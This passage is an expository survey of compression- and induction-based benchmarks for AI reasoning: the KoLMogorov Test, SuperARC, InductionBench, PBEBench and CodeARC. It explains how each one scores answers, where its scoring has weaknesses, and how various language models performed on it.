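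Hernández-Orallo shows why the rate of decline depends on how programs are encoded. Suppose each character takes four bits, and one of the 16 characters marks the end of the program. Adding a character multiplies the number of programs by 15 and divides the weight of each by 16, so the total weight at each length falls by only a sixteenth. Programs of up to about 11 characters hold half of all the weight. With 12-bit characters, that length rises to about 2,800 characters.

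Making the weights decline more slowly with program length gives harder tasks a larger share of the score but does not remove the limit. As long as the weights add up to 1, the combined share of all programs beyond a given length must approach zero as that length increases. Legg and Veness sampled long programs more heavily, which measures performance on them more precisely but leaves their share of the score unchanged.

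Hernández-Orallo prefers to report success at each level of difficulty, in a plot he calls an agent response curve. The curve distinguishes an agent that is reliable on easy tasks from one that is erratic on them but manages some hard ones, even if their total scores are equal. Adding up the results from all levels with equal weight gives the last column of the table, where an agent that can handle tasks twice as difficult scores twice as much.

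Such a curve requires a difficulty value for every task, which the AIQ test does not calculate. Users could plot reward against the length of the sampled program instead, but a long program may have a short equivalent, and even an environment that no short program can produce may be easy to do well in.

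## The KoLMogorov Test and SuperARC: scoring by compression

The C-test scores only the letter an examinee gives, and the AIQ test scores only the rewards an agent earns, so neither requires the examinee to state the rule it has found. Two newer tests require a program or formula that describes the data, and give more credit for a shorter one. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the KoLMogorov Test, in which a language model is given a sequence of numbers and must write the shortest program that outputs it. SuperARC, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, applies a similar idea to short strings of digits and combines the results into a single score.

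### Any program that reproduces the data is correct

Each item in the KoLMogorov Test is a sequence of bytes, written as numbers from 0 to 255. One example has 74 numbers, which take up 592 bits uncompressed. It opens with 22 numbers in no apparent order, continues with 110, 113, 116 and so on up to 173, then has two more arithmetic runs and ends by repeating seven of the opening numbers. The file compressor gzip doesn't shrink this sequence, because it exploits repeated stretches and frequent symbols but not arithmetic runs. A program that lists the first 22 numbers, generates the runs and copies the repeated part needs only 320 bits.

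The examiner withholds no terms, so the test needs no answer key. For the item 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, a doubling program and a chord-counting program would both be correct because both output the five terms, regardless of what they would output next. The examiner only has to run the program and compare its output with the data, so there is no dispute over the right continuation. However, the test doesn't directly check whether the program can predict unseen terms.

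A program that just prints the data is also correct, and for short data it may be the shortest. In Python, the list `[1,2,4,8,16]` takes 12 characters, while `[2**n for n in range(5)]` takes 24. For the first twenty powers of two, the list takes 89 characters and the rule only 25. Grading by length therefore works only if the sequence is long enough that a rule is shorter than the list.

### How the KoLMogorov Test measures length

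Yoran and colleagues report the share of sequences that a model reproduces exactly, which they call accuracy, and a compression rate:

compression rate = (1 + bits in the stored answer) / bits in the raw data.

The stored answer is the model's program if the program is correct and the raw data otherwise. The extra bit records which one it is. A sequence of 128 bytes has 1,024 bits, so a correct program of 400 bits gives a rate of 401/1,024, or 0.39, and a wrong program gives 1.00. But a correct program of 1,100 bits gives 1.08, which is worse than a wrong program's rate. Storing the raw data whenever a correct program is longer would fix this.

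A third measure, precision, covers only the correct programs. It divides the length of the program by the length of the gzip-compressed data. Lower values are better, and a value above 1 means gzip compressed the data more than the model did.

Program length depends on how the program is encoded. For models that write Python, Yoran and colleagues compress the code with gzip before measuring it. They also trained models to write in a small purpose-built language, where each line's length in bits is log₂ of the number of available functions, plus the bits needed for the function's arguments. One trained model's programs took up 5.26 times as much space as the data when stored as plain text, but only 0.59 times as much after gzip. In theory, the choice of reference machine adds only a constant that hardly matters for long outputs, but in practice it can change a score about ninefold.

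Running time doesn't affect the score as long as the program finishes within five seconds. The Python standard library's code doesn't count toward program length, so calling a long library function adds only the function's name.

### Results on speech, text, DNA and synthetic data

The real data are Wikipedia text, human DNA and recorded speech in three formats, about a megabyte of each. Nobody knows the shortest program for any of these sequences. For the synthetic data, Yoran and colleagues sampled programs in a language they designed. The programs start with short lists, ranges or repeated numbers, then reverse, filter, add, interleave or join them.

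Besides gzip, they used a language model as a compressor. The model assigns a probability p to each next number, and arithmetic coding encodes that number in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts well compresses well. The figures leave out the size of the model, which the recipient would need to recover the data. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) reports that models that compress code better also do better on coding tasks, and that the relationship is logarithmic, where an earlier study had found a linear one. The KoLMogorov Test also requires the model to write the regularities it finds as a program.

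The prompted models date from 2024. The table gives results for sequences of up to 128 bytes.

| Data | Size after gzip (raw = 1) | Size with a language model (raw = 1) | Llama 3.1 405B correct | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 1.147 | 0.697 | 35.6% | 69.5% | 1.34 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.621 | 0.319 | 15.0% | 36.4% | 1.43 |
| Speech, sound features only | 1.250 | 0.739 | 29.6% | 83.8% | 1.33 |
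| DNA | 1.182 | 0.750 | 24.8% | 50.3% | 1.73 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.782 | 0.611 | 6.5% | 54.2% | 1.94 |
| Synthetic | 0.943 | 0.449 | 33.3% | 44.7% | 1.65 |

GPT-4o seems to have done better on most of the real data than on the synthetic sequences, which follow simple rules, because it copied the input. Yoran and colleagues read 25 of its correct programs for each kind of data. At least 24 of the 25 repeated the input for each kind of real data, compared with 5 of the 25 for synthetic data. An accuracy of 83.8 per cent on sound features therefore mostly reflects careful copying. Some programs disguised the copying, such as one in which Llama split the input into several named lists and rejoined them. Checking program length reveals such copying without reading the code, and every prompted model's correct programs were on average longer than the gzipped data.

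More reasoning before answering made little difference at the time. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model from September 2024, averaged 57.2 per cent correct across the six kinds of data, against 56.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Longer sequences were harder, although in principle they offer more to compress. Llama 3.1 405B reproduced 47.1 per cent of 16-byte sequences of 8-bit speech, but only 14.2 per cent of 128-byte sequences. These models are now two years old, so their scores don't show what current systems can do.

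Yoran and colleagues trained models called SeqCoder on up to a million pairs of programs and sequences. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, reproduced 92.5 per cent of new synthetic sequences and achieved a compression rate of 0.38, better than gzip or the language model. On real sequences of 128 bytes, it was correct at most 0.1 per cent of the time.

The training data may explain part of this collapse. A sampled program contained at most five hard-coded lists of 25 numbers each, so none could print 128 patternless numbers. GPT-4o could resort to copying the numbers, but SeqCoder had never seen a program that copied so many. SeqCoder also succeeded on synthetic data partly because it wrote programs in the same language that had generated the sequences, and the encoding suited that language.

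### Why nobody can certify a perfect score

Yoran and colleagues say their test "by definition cannot saturate", because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) explains how it can still be approximated. The method runs every program up to roughly the length of the data for t steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed the data and stopped. As t grows, this length eventually falls to the true complexity, but no procedure can tell in every case whether it has done so.

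Because of the five-second limit, an examiner could in principle find the shortest program, as with Levin complexity, by trying every candidate and stopping each one when its time is up. This is infeasible in practice because there are about 10^90 strings of 300 bits. An examinee could therefore reach the best possible score without anyone being able to prove it. The test can still saturate, in the sense that scores stop improving, and nobody would know whether the examinees had reached their limits or the data could not be compressed further.

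The same uncertainty affects low scores. Most strings have no structure to find, because there are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of all n-bit strings has a program that saves more than 10 bits. Speech and text do have structure, as the language model's compression shows, but we don't know how much of it a program could exploit in a single 128-byte snippet. The test can soundly compare two examinees on the same data, but it can't measure how far either is from the best possible score.

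### SuperARC and its sequences

SuperARC is meant to measure that distance. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues present it in *SuperARC* as a test for artificial superintelligence, and its name refers to the ARC-AGI benchmark. In King's College London's press statement, *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), the senior author Hector Zenil called it a step towards "an objective, universal test". The work had been public for over a year by then. The psychologist Gary Marcus took the results as support for his view that large language models are not moving towards real intelligence.

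The test has several parts and two kinds of sequence. Integer sequences come in three classes:

- Low complexity: a person easily recognises the pattern.
- Medium complexity: a longer recursive formula generates the numbers.
- High complexity: the numbers look random.

The binary sequences are either random or "climbers". Climbers are strings that are much longer than their neighbours when strings of many lengths are sorted by estimated complexity. For example, 0101010101 is a climber because it is as simple as many shorter strings.

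In one experiment, three time-series forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary strings. On climbers, Lag-Llama was right 70 per cent of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In another, ChatGPT wrote code in seven programming languages to reproduce integer sequences, and most of its correct programs just printed them. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues quote a prompt for code "to produce the sequence", with no explanations or comments. It does not require the code to be short, so a print statement satisfies it. The KoLMogorov Test's prompt, by contrast, specifies that the program should be as concise as possible.

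### Estimating complexity from small Turing machines

SuperARC needs a measure of complexity to grade answers and sort sequences. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that ordinary compressors are of little use on short strings, and in the table above, gzip makes several kinds of short data longer. SuperARC instead uses two methods that Zenil helped develop.

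The Coding Theorem Method takes its name from a theorem by Levin. It concerns a probability m(x) that resembles Solomonoff's M(x), except that the random program must output exactly x and then stop. The theorem states that

K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1),

where O(1) is an error that stays below some constant for every x. The method estimates m(x) by running a vast number of very small Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. According to Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation*, there are (4n + 2)^(2n) machines with n states and two symbols, or about 27 trillion for n = 5. If one in 1,024 of the machines that stop leaves a particular string on the tape, the string's estimated complexity is 10 bits. The computation is very expensive, but it has to be done only once, and the results go into a table.

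The table covers only short strings. For longer ones, the Block Decomposition Method, which *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) sets out, cuts the string into blocks, looks each block up and adds the values:

BDM(x) = Σ [CTM(xᵢ) + log₂ mᵢ].

The sum runs over the different blocks xᵢ, where CTM(xᵢ) is the value of xᵢ in the table and mᵢ is the number of times it occurs. If a block with a CTM value of 25 bits occurs eight times, it adds 25 + 3 = 28 bits instead of 200.

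This method handles exact repetition well but other regularities between blocks badly. For example, the numbers from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary (0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111) form a 64-digit string that one line of code can generate. But if the method cuts the string into blocks of four, every block is different, so it gives the string the highest value that any 64-digit string can have. With longer blocks, the same problem arises in longer strings. Sakabe and colleagues, who include two of SuperARC's authors, concede that the method gives too high a value when different blocks share structure. They propose a version that can describe one block by reference to another, but prove that finding the best such description is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method for it is known.

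### Four kinds of answer and one score

The main score comes from SuperARC-seq, in which language models had to give a formula for each of 100 binary sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues sort the answers into four categories with different weights. The examples here are for the string 0101010101.

| Category | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, neither a copy nor a list of positions | Write 01 five times | 1 |
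| Correct, "ordinal" | Put a 1 at positions 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 1/10 |
| Correct, "print" | Print 0101010101 | 1/100 |
| Incorrect | Write 10 five times | 0 |

If ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers in the three correct categories, the score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100.

Each δ is meant to reward compression. For a single answer, δ equals tanh(B(sequence) / B(answer)), where B is the block-method complexity, rescaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values possible for an object of that size. Tanh maps any positive ratio to a value between 0 and 1. The δ for a category is the harmonic mean of the δ values for its answers.

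The rescaling appears to defeat the purpose because it removes size, which is what compression reduces. Suppose a sequence of 1,000 bits has a shortest program of 50 bits. The sequence is very simple for its size, with B around 0.05. The program is very complex for its size, with B close to 1, because a shortest program can hardly be compressed further. The ratio is therefore about 0.05, and so is δ. A copy has the same complexity as the sequence, so its ratio is 1 and its δ is tanh(1) = 0.762. A copy therefore scores higher than an excellent compression. The published figures fit this pattern, with δ between 0.710 and 0.762 for copies but only 0.449 for the genuine formulas that Claude 3.5 found.

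The score therefore depends mostly on the category weights, which depend on the program's form. In Python, `f'{341:010b}'` writes the number 341 in binary and yields 0101010101. This program copies the string in another notation, but it would seem to earn the full weight because it neither prints the string nor lists positions. Scoring by length alone avoids this loophole, since the number encoding a long random string would take about as many bits as the string.

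The weights also result in low scores on random strings. If a string has no description shorter than itself, printing it is the best possible answer, but a model that always did so could score at most 0.01.

### Results by model version

The published ranking covers 28 language models, none of which scored above 0.042 out of a possible 1. This table lists some of them, with each model's release date added.

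| Model | Released | Genuine formula | Positions | Copy | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0.004 |
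| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

When the article appeared, the top scorer was about sixteen months old and GPT-4o about two years old. The newest models, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3, were six months old, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 were seven. Claude 4.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen 3 and a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 also scored zero. A few entries, such as "Gemini" and "Meta", have no version number.

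Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have regressed in algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests designed around people. Fifteen models got all 100 sequences wrong, but these zeros may not reflect their ability, because any of them could have scored by copying the sequences. GPT-4o, one of the fifteen, had reproduced more than half of the much longer real sequences in the KoLMogorov Test. Perhaps the models tried to find a formula each time instead of copying and made mistakes, or perhaps the marking failed to recognise their answers. We can't tell which from the scores, and neither would amount to a loss of reasoning ability.

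To show that the score is robust, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recalculated it on random samples of 25 to 100 sequences, and it barely changed. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a small group of sequences, but a model that fails on all 100 will score zero on any sample of them.

### Hernández-Orallo's criticisms

Hernández-Orallo, who has a competing test, objects mainly that SuperARC uses a fixed set of sequences, does not check for rival continuations, and treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination.

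The complaint about the inventory is correct for the published version, which has a fixed list of 100 binary and 90 integer sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that the test can easily generate new problems, and they count this among its defences against contamination. The method allows this, but the reported scores come from the fixed list.

The objection about rival rules applies to only part of the test. In SuperARC-seq, as in the KoLMogorov Test, an answer is correct if it reproduces the whole sequence, so a rival rule doesn't affect the result. But when a forecasting model has to predict a hidden last digit, a different digit may follow from a rule that is just as short. The C-test would have excluded such an item. Without that check, some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable.

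The dispute about knowledge concerns the integer sequences, on which language models did considerably better and gave more genuine formulas. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memory of familiar sequences and therefore left integers out of the ranking. Hernández-Orallo replies that with so narrow a test, it is unsurprising that models mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence". This is a good point, because a short binary string gives a solver little to work with. Models could also have done better on integers because an integer carries more information than a binary digit and ordinary formulas suit integers better. Testing models on new integer sequences from freshly sampled formulas would have helped to separate memory from reasoning.

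### The authors' estimator as the gold standard

The top entry in the ranking, with a score of 1.000, combines the uncomputable agent AIXI with the Coding Theorem and Block Decomposition methods. Its score is a theoretical target rather than an ordinary measurement, since tanh never quite reaches 1 and the article says that the two methods "would achieve" perfect scores. The gap of more than 0.95 between this entry and the best language model therefore does not come from testing both.

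Even a real contest would favour the estimator, because it would select the sequences and measure the complexity of the answers as well as compete. A climber is a string that the Coding Theorem Method already rates as simple because many of its small machines have produced it. The method therefore has programs for that string on file, so the estimator can look up a rule that a language model would have to find.

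The estimates are also open to doubt. Vitányi objects that the method ignores the constant in Levin's theorem, which he puts at well over 100 bits. The complexities being estimated are below about 20 bits, so the error could far exceed the estimate. He calls the approach "only suggestive". However, *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), by Zenil and three co-authors, reports that the estimates remain stable when a different type of small machine replaces the usual one. This is some reason to trust the method's ranking of short strings, but it does not establish their complexity in bits.

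Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that block size can change the ranking of sequences and that the method may miss patterns that cross block boundaries. They defend the method by arguing that the models fail mostly on short sequences, where the estimates are best, and across broad ranges of complexity, where small errors don't matter. They add that a baseline using systematic program search led to similar conclusions.

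This defence works for the finding that models often copied, since anyone can recognise a copy without estimating its complexity, but it doesn't justify the perfect score. A fair comparison would draw sequences from a source independent of the estimator, have every system submit programs in the same language, and count the programs' bits in the same way.

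## InductionBench and PBEBench: string rules from a known class

The C-test's designers searched for rival programs and discarded items that had them, while the KoLMogorov Test accepts any program that reproduces the data. A test can also limit the number of rival answers by telling the examinee in advance which class of functions the hidden one belongs to. If the class is narrow enough, a finite set of examples can rule out every member but one. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests language models this way. PBEBench, which is modelled on the history of languages, also specifies a class, but its examples usually fit several answers.

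### Functions with a fixed window

Each item in InductionBench shows pairs of input and output strings, and the examinee must state the rules that turn each input into its output. The rules replace or delete single letters. In the input strictly local (ISL) class, what happens to a letter depends only on that letter and the k − 1 letters before it in the input.

For the formal definition, let tails(u) record what a function f adds to its output for each possible continuation of the string u. Then f is ISL with window k if

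tails(u₁) = tails(u₂) whenever u₁ and u₂ end in the same k − 1 letters.

For example, the rule "b becomes a if the two letters before it are ba" applies to strings of a's and b's and has a window of 3. Given the input babab, the function changes the third and fifth letters to a, because each comes right after ba in the input, and copies the other letters. The output is baaaa.

InductionBench also uses two output strictly local classes, in which the window covers letters already written. The left version (L-OSL) works from left to right. Given the same rule and input, it has written baaa by the time it reaches the last letter. The last two letters written are aa, so the final b stays and the output is baaab. The right version (R-OSL) works from right to left.

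All three classes are at the bottom of the subregular hierarchy, a ranking of string functions that need only a fixed amount of memory.

### Characteristic samples

A characteristic sample is a finite set of examples from which a known algorithm provably recovers the function, given its class. For an ISL function with window k, Hua and colleagues use every string of up to k letters, paired with its output. The example above has 15 such pairs, counting the empty string, and the output differs from the input in only one of them, bab → baa.

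The rule can be recovered from these pairs by hand. The input ba gives ba, and bab gives baa, so a b after ba becomes an a. The same comparison shows that the last letter of each of the other seven three-letter strings does not change. In a longer string, each letter from the third on forms one of these eight strings with the two letters before it, and the shorter examples cover the first two letters, so no other ISL function with window 3 fits the pairs.

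If the prompt didn't give the function's class, window size and alphabet, other functions would also fit the 15 pairs. One of them changes b after ba except when another a comes before the ba, so it leaves abab unchanged where the intended function gives abaa. It agrees with all 15 pairs because none is long enough to show the exception. But it needs a window of 4, which the stated size rules out. An examinee that proposes this function has therefore ignored information in the prompt, and its mistake can't be blamed on an ambiguous item.

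The guarantee is less clear for the output-based classes. Finite characteristic samples exist for them too, but Hua and colleagues use a simpler definition that includes every input-output pair whose output has at most k letters. If a function deletes every b that follows ba in the output, then ba, bab, babb and so on all give ba, so the sample is infinite. The benchmark has to cut it off, and whether the remaining pairs always determine the function depends on the cutoff.

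### Scoring correctness and minimality

Even when only one function fits, an examinee can describe it in many ways. Suppose a becomes b whenever it follows b, which InductionBench writes as b ∘ a → b. Adding a second rule, ab ∘ a → b, changes nothing, because the first rule already covers that case. Hua and colleagues generate each function from a list of rules without such redundancy and compare the examinee's list with it. They report three measures:

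- Recall is the share of the true rules that the examinee found.
- Precision is the share of the examinee's rules that are true ones.
- Compatibility is 1 if the examinee's rules reproduce every pair shown, and 0 otherwise.

The redundant list above has a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 50 per cent and full compatibility. Simplicity therefore affects the grade but not which function counts as correct. Compatibility is measured only on the given strings, which is enough for ISL functions because rules that stay within the announced window and fit the characteristic sample are right for every string.

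Precision also penalises an examinee that writes a separate rule for each example. Splitting a general rule into a few narrower ones is a milder version of this fault, but it can still make the answer wrong. Hua and colleagues present "a becomes b after ab" and "a becomes b after bb" as a wordier equivalent of b ∘ a → b, but the two rules don't cover the string ba, where only one letter comes before the a.

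### Results on InductionBench

The main experiment used alphabets of two to four letters, windows of 2 to 4 letters, and one to three rules, with ten random functions for each combination. The number of possible functions grows quickly with these settings. Four letters and a window of 4 give 4⁴ = 256 possible windows, and there are about 2.8 million ways to choose three of them for the rules to act on. The characteristic sample for an ISL item of that size has 340 pairs, excluding the empty string, and the models saw twice that many.

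The table gives the results for these largest items.

| Model | Recall, ISL | Recall, L-OSL | Recall, R-OSL | Compatible, out of 30 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 7% | 13% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 17% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 23% | 3% | 0 |
| o1-mini | 37% | 43% | 27% | 0 |
| o3-mini | 73% | 67% | 63% | 5 |

The claim in the paper's subtitle that language models "fail in the simplest complexity class" is too sweeping even for the models of the time. Across all alphabets and numbers of rules, o3-mini's answers were compatible for 86 of 90 ISL functions with window 2, 77 with window 3 and 39 with window 4. The right-to-left class was harder, with counts of 82, 58 and 29. In another experiment with five letters, a window of 5 and four or five rules, o3-mini got no function fully right. OpenAI released o3-mini in January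 2025, so these scores don't describe current systems.

The models did worse with more examples. Compatibility fell almost to zero when the prompt held four or five times as many pairs as the characteristic sample, but it fell much less when the same pairs were repeated to reach the same prompt length. Hua and colleagues conclude that the models were not refining a hypothesis as evidence came in. That is plausible, but the added ISL pairs were also harder to interpret. The characteristic sample already contains every string of up to k letters, so any new string must be longer, and several rules may act on it at once.

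### PBEBench and the order of sound changes

*PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026) takes its task from historical linguistics, where researchers reconstruct the sound changes that turned an ancestral language into a modern one. The order of the changes matters. For example, the word for "snail" in Tusom, a language of north-east India, comes from an older form, *lin*. One change removed *n* at the end of words, and a later one altered *i* at the end of words. If the vowel change had come first, the *i* would have stayed the same because an *n* still followed it, and the modern word would be *li*.

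In PBEBench, the hidden program is a cascade, an ordered list of rules that each replace one short string with another wherever it occurs. The prompt illustrates the task with three pairs: abc → edc, ebc → edc and aba → aba. One solution replaces bc with dc and then ad with ed, so that abc becomes adc and then edc. In the opposite order, the rule for ad would not change abc, and the result would be adc.

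In linguistics, one rule feeds another if it creates something for the later rule to act on, as here, and bleeds it if it removes something the later rule needed. The generator also tracks counter-feeding and counter-bleeding, in which a rule comes too late to feed or bleed another. PBEBench-Lite has 1,008 items with cascades of two to five rules, balanced across all 16 combinations of these four relations. The full set has 1,216 items with cascades of up to 20 rules.

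Any cascade that turns every input shown into the right output is accepted as correct, and there may be several. For the example above, an examinee could also replace abc with edc and then ebc with edc. This amounts to memorising two words, and it leaves the unseen input bc unchanged, whereas the first solution changes it to dc. The prompt limits the number of rules and the length of each string, which prevents only some memorising. In PBEBench-Lite, an item has five pairs, and a hidden rule changes fewer than two of them on average. The examples are therefore far from a characteristic sample, and a correct answer does not show that the examinee found the hidden cascade.

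In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested solvers developed for PBEBench on real data from 3,077 pairs of ancestral and descendant languages. The solvers reproduced the data for about 70 to 80 per cent of the pairs when they could use many rules, but for only about 30 per cent when the rules had to be compact. The paper attributes the gap to scoring that favours patching individual examples over finding general rules.

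### Results on PBEBench

With one attempt per item, GPT-5 solved 72.4 per cent of PBEBench-Lite, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, solved 62.5 per cent. Models that did not reason at length before answering did far worse. Qwen3-32B solved 1.8 per cent without such reasoning and 41.9 per cent with it. The latest version of the paper has conflicting figures for two other models, including o3-mini, which is listed at both 19.6 and 52.8 per cent.

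On the full set, the models had several attempts, which is fair because a solver can check each cascade against the examples before submitting it.

| Rules in the hidden cascade | gpt-oss-120b, 32 attempts | GPT-5, 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | not tested |
| 10 | 84% | 94% (one attempt) |
| 15 | 50% | not tested |
| 20 | 5% | 34% |
| 25 | not tested | 14% |
| 30 | not tested | 5% |

Cascade length predicted failure better than any of the four relations did. For GPT-5 on PBEBench-Lite, feeding and bleeding also lowered the success rate, while the two reverse relations had no clear independent effect. Naik and colleagues regard the interaction between rules as the main source of difficulty, but their side experiment casts some doubt on this for the strongest models. When they supplied the correct rules in the wrong order, GPT-5 restored a working order 99.7 per cent of the time and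 gpt-oss-120b 97.5 per cent. With at most five rules there are only 120 possible orders, but the result suggests that finding the rules was much harder than ordering them.

Across eleven open models, scores on PBEBench-Lite also had a correlation of 0.83 with success on 21 real sound-change problems. The correlation for SLR-Bench, a test of logical rules, was 0.81, so there is little reason to think that PBEBench's linguistic design makes it a better predictor.

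### Induction or the execution of an algorithm?

The proof that makes an InductionBench item fair also provides a method for solving it. A critic can therefore object that the test measures whether an examinee can carry out a known algorithm, which takes deduction and careful bookkeeping. For the ISL functions, the method is little more than repeating the comparison of ba with bab above for every short string. A model that could run code would need only a short program to do this.

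Hua and colleagues anticipate the objection and offer two variants of the benchmark. One withholds the class and the window size. The other uses a broader class, for which no known algorithm can reliably learn the function from a finite sample. Both make a ready-made method less useful but weaken the guarantee. Without the window size, the function that treats abab as an exception again fits the 15 pairs, and in the broader class there is no guarantee that the data are sufficient.

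Failures on the original benchmark are still informative despite this objection, because the prompt did not supply the algorithm. A model had to recall it, devise it or find the rules some other way. The number of comparisons doesn't fully explain the failures either. With a window of 4, going from two letters to four raises the characteristic sample for an ISL function from 30 pairs to 340, yet o3-mini got 11 of 30 functions fully right in both cases. High scores are harder to interpret, because once an examinee has the method, a larger window only gives it more pairs to compare. Even items too large for any person to finish would require more computation but no new idea, so InductionBench can keep generating larger items without measuring greater ability.

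PBEBench is less exposed because no efficient general method is known for finding its cascades. With 52 letters and strings of up to three letters on each side of a rule, there are about 2 × 10¹⁰ possible rules and about 10²⁰⁶ cascades of 20 rules. But the examples rule out most of these, since a useful rule must match something in the data. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that a large search space does not prove the task is hard.

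*ReaComp* gave coding agents about 100 records of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on benchmark items and had them write general solvers, which are reusable search programs in ordinary Python. Seven solvers together solved 84.7 per cent of the full set without calling a language model, while gpt-oss-120b solved 68.4 per cent with 32 attempts. A small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 24.9 per cent when it worked on each item separately. The best solver it wrote using the reasoning records solved 74.7 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent for a solver it wrote without them.

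As with Sanghi's IQ-test program, a specialised solver can do well on such a test without any wider ability. Here, however, AI models wrote the solvers, and finding a method that works across hundreds of items itself takes considerable induction. A PBEBench score therefore means little unless the examiner also reports whether the examinee could write and run code and whether it could reuse a solver from one item to the next.

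## CodeARC: letting the solver choose the examples

PBEBench gives the examinee a fixed set of examples and accepts any program that fits them, even one that differs from the intended program. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, instead lets the examinee ask for more examples. With the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, asking for the sixth term would rule out either doubling, which gives 32, or the chord rule, which gives 31.

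### Queries and counterexamples

Each CodeARC item hides a Python function. The examinee starts with ten input-output pairs and can then take two kinds of action:

- It can choose an input and see the hidden function's output. It may see 30 pairs in all, counting the first ten.
- It can submit a program to an oracle, here a piece of software that has access to the hidden function. The oracle looks for an input on which the two programs differ and returns it as a counterexample. The examinee gets two of these checks, and the second is final.

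The oracle uses differential testing: it runs the hidden program and the solver's candidate on inputs generated to make them disagree. Each candidate is therefore tested on inputs chosen for it, not just on a list written in advance. But the oracle can try only finitely many inputs, so a pass means only that it found no difference. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which AI agents rebuild whole programs they can run but not read, has the same limitation.

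In one CodeARC item, the hidden function returned True for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and False for [1, 2, 2, 4, 5]. The model queried the function on ten more inputs, inferred that it checks a list for duplicates, and submitted a program that compared every pair of elements. The oracle returned the counterexample [1, 2, 3, 4, [5, 6], [5, 6]]. The hidden function crashes on this input because it converts the list to a Python set, and a set cannot contain lists. The model rewrote its program to use a set and passed. Its first program was arguably the better duplicate checker, but a submission has to match the hidden function's behavior, even where that behavior is accidental.

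The 1,114 functions come from three public collections of programming exercises and are 2 to 74 lines long. People wrote the exercises, so the benchmark keeps part of the human ceiling. The protocol would also work with functions from a generator, since the oracle only has to run the hidden function.

### Scores with and without function names

Wei and colleagues tested 18 models on two versions of the benchmark. One version shows the hidden function's name, such as `is_palindrome`, and the other replaces every name with `solution`. The table gives some of the results.

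| Model | Solved, name shown | Solved, name hidden | Average pairs seen, name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.5% | 52.7% | 16.0 |
| o1-mini | 53.2% | 47.7% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 41.3% | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.0% | 33.8% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 28.7% | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 15.8% | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% | 4.8% | 29.3 |

Wei and colleagues call the effect of hiding the function names modest, which is fair for o3-mini, but Qwen2.5-7B lost almost half its score and Llama 3.2 3B lost more than half. A name can help by describing the function or by matching a public exercise in the model's training data, and these scores can't be used to separate the two effects.

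The experiment also shows that a program that fits the examples is often still wrong. Across both versions, the first program from o3-mini, the best model tested, fitted the ten starting examples in 1,506 cases, and in 640 of those (42%) the oracle found a difference from the hidden function.

The model's own queries did less to fix this than one might expect. With only the ten starting pairs, o3-mini solved 51.3 per cent of the items, and allowing it 30 pairs raised that to 56.1 per cent. Only 38.9 per cent of its first programs passed the oracle, so much of its final score came from the second attempt. A single counterexample from the oracle seems to have helped o3-mini more than twenty inputs it chose itself.

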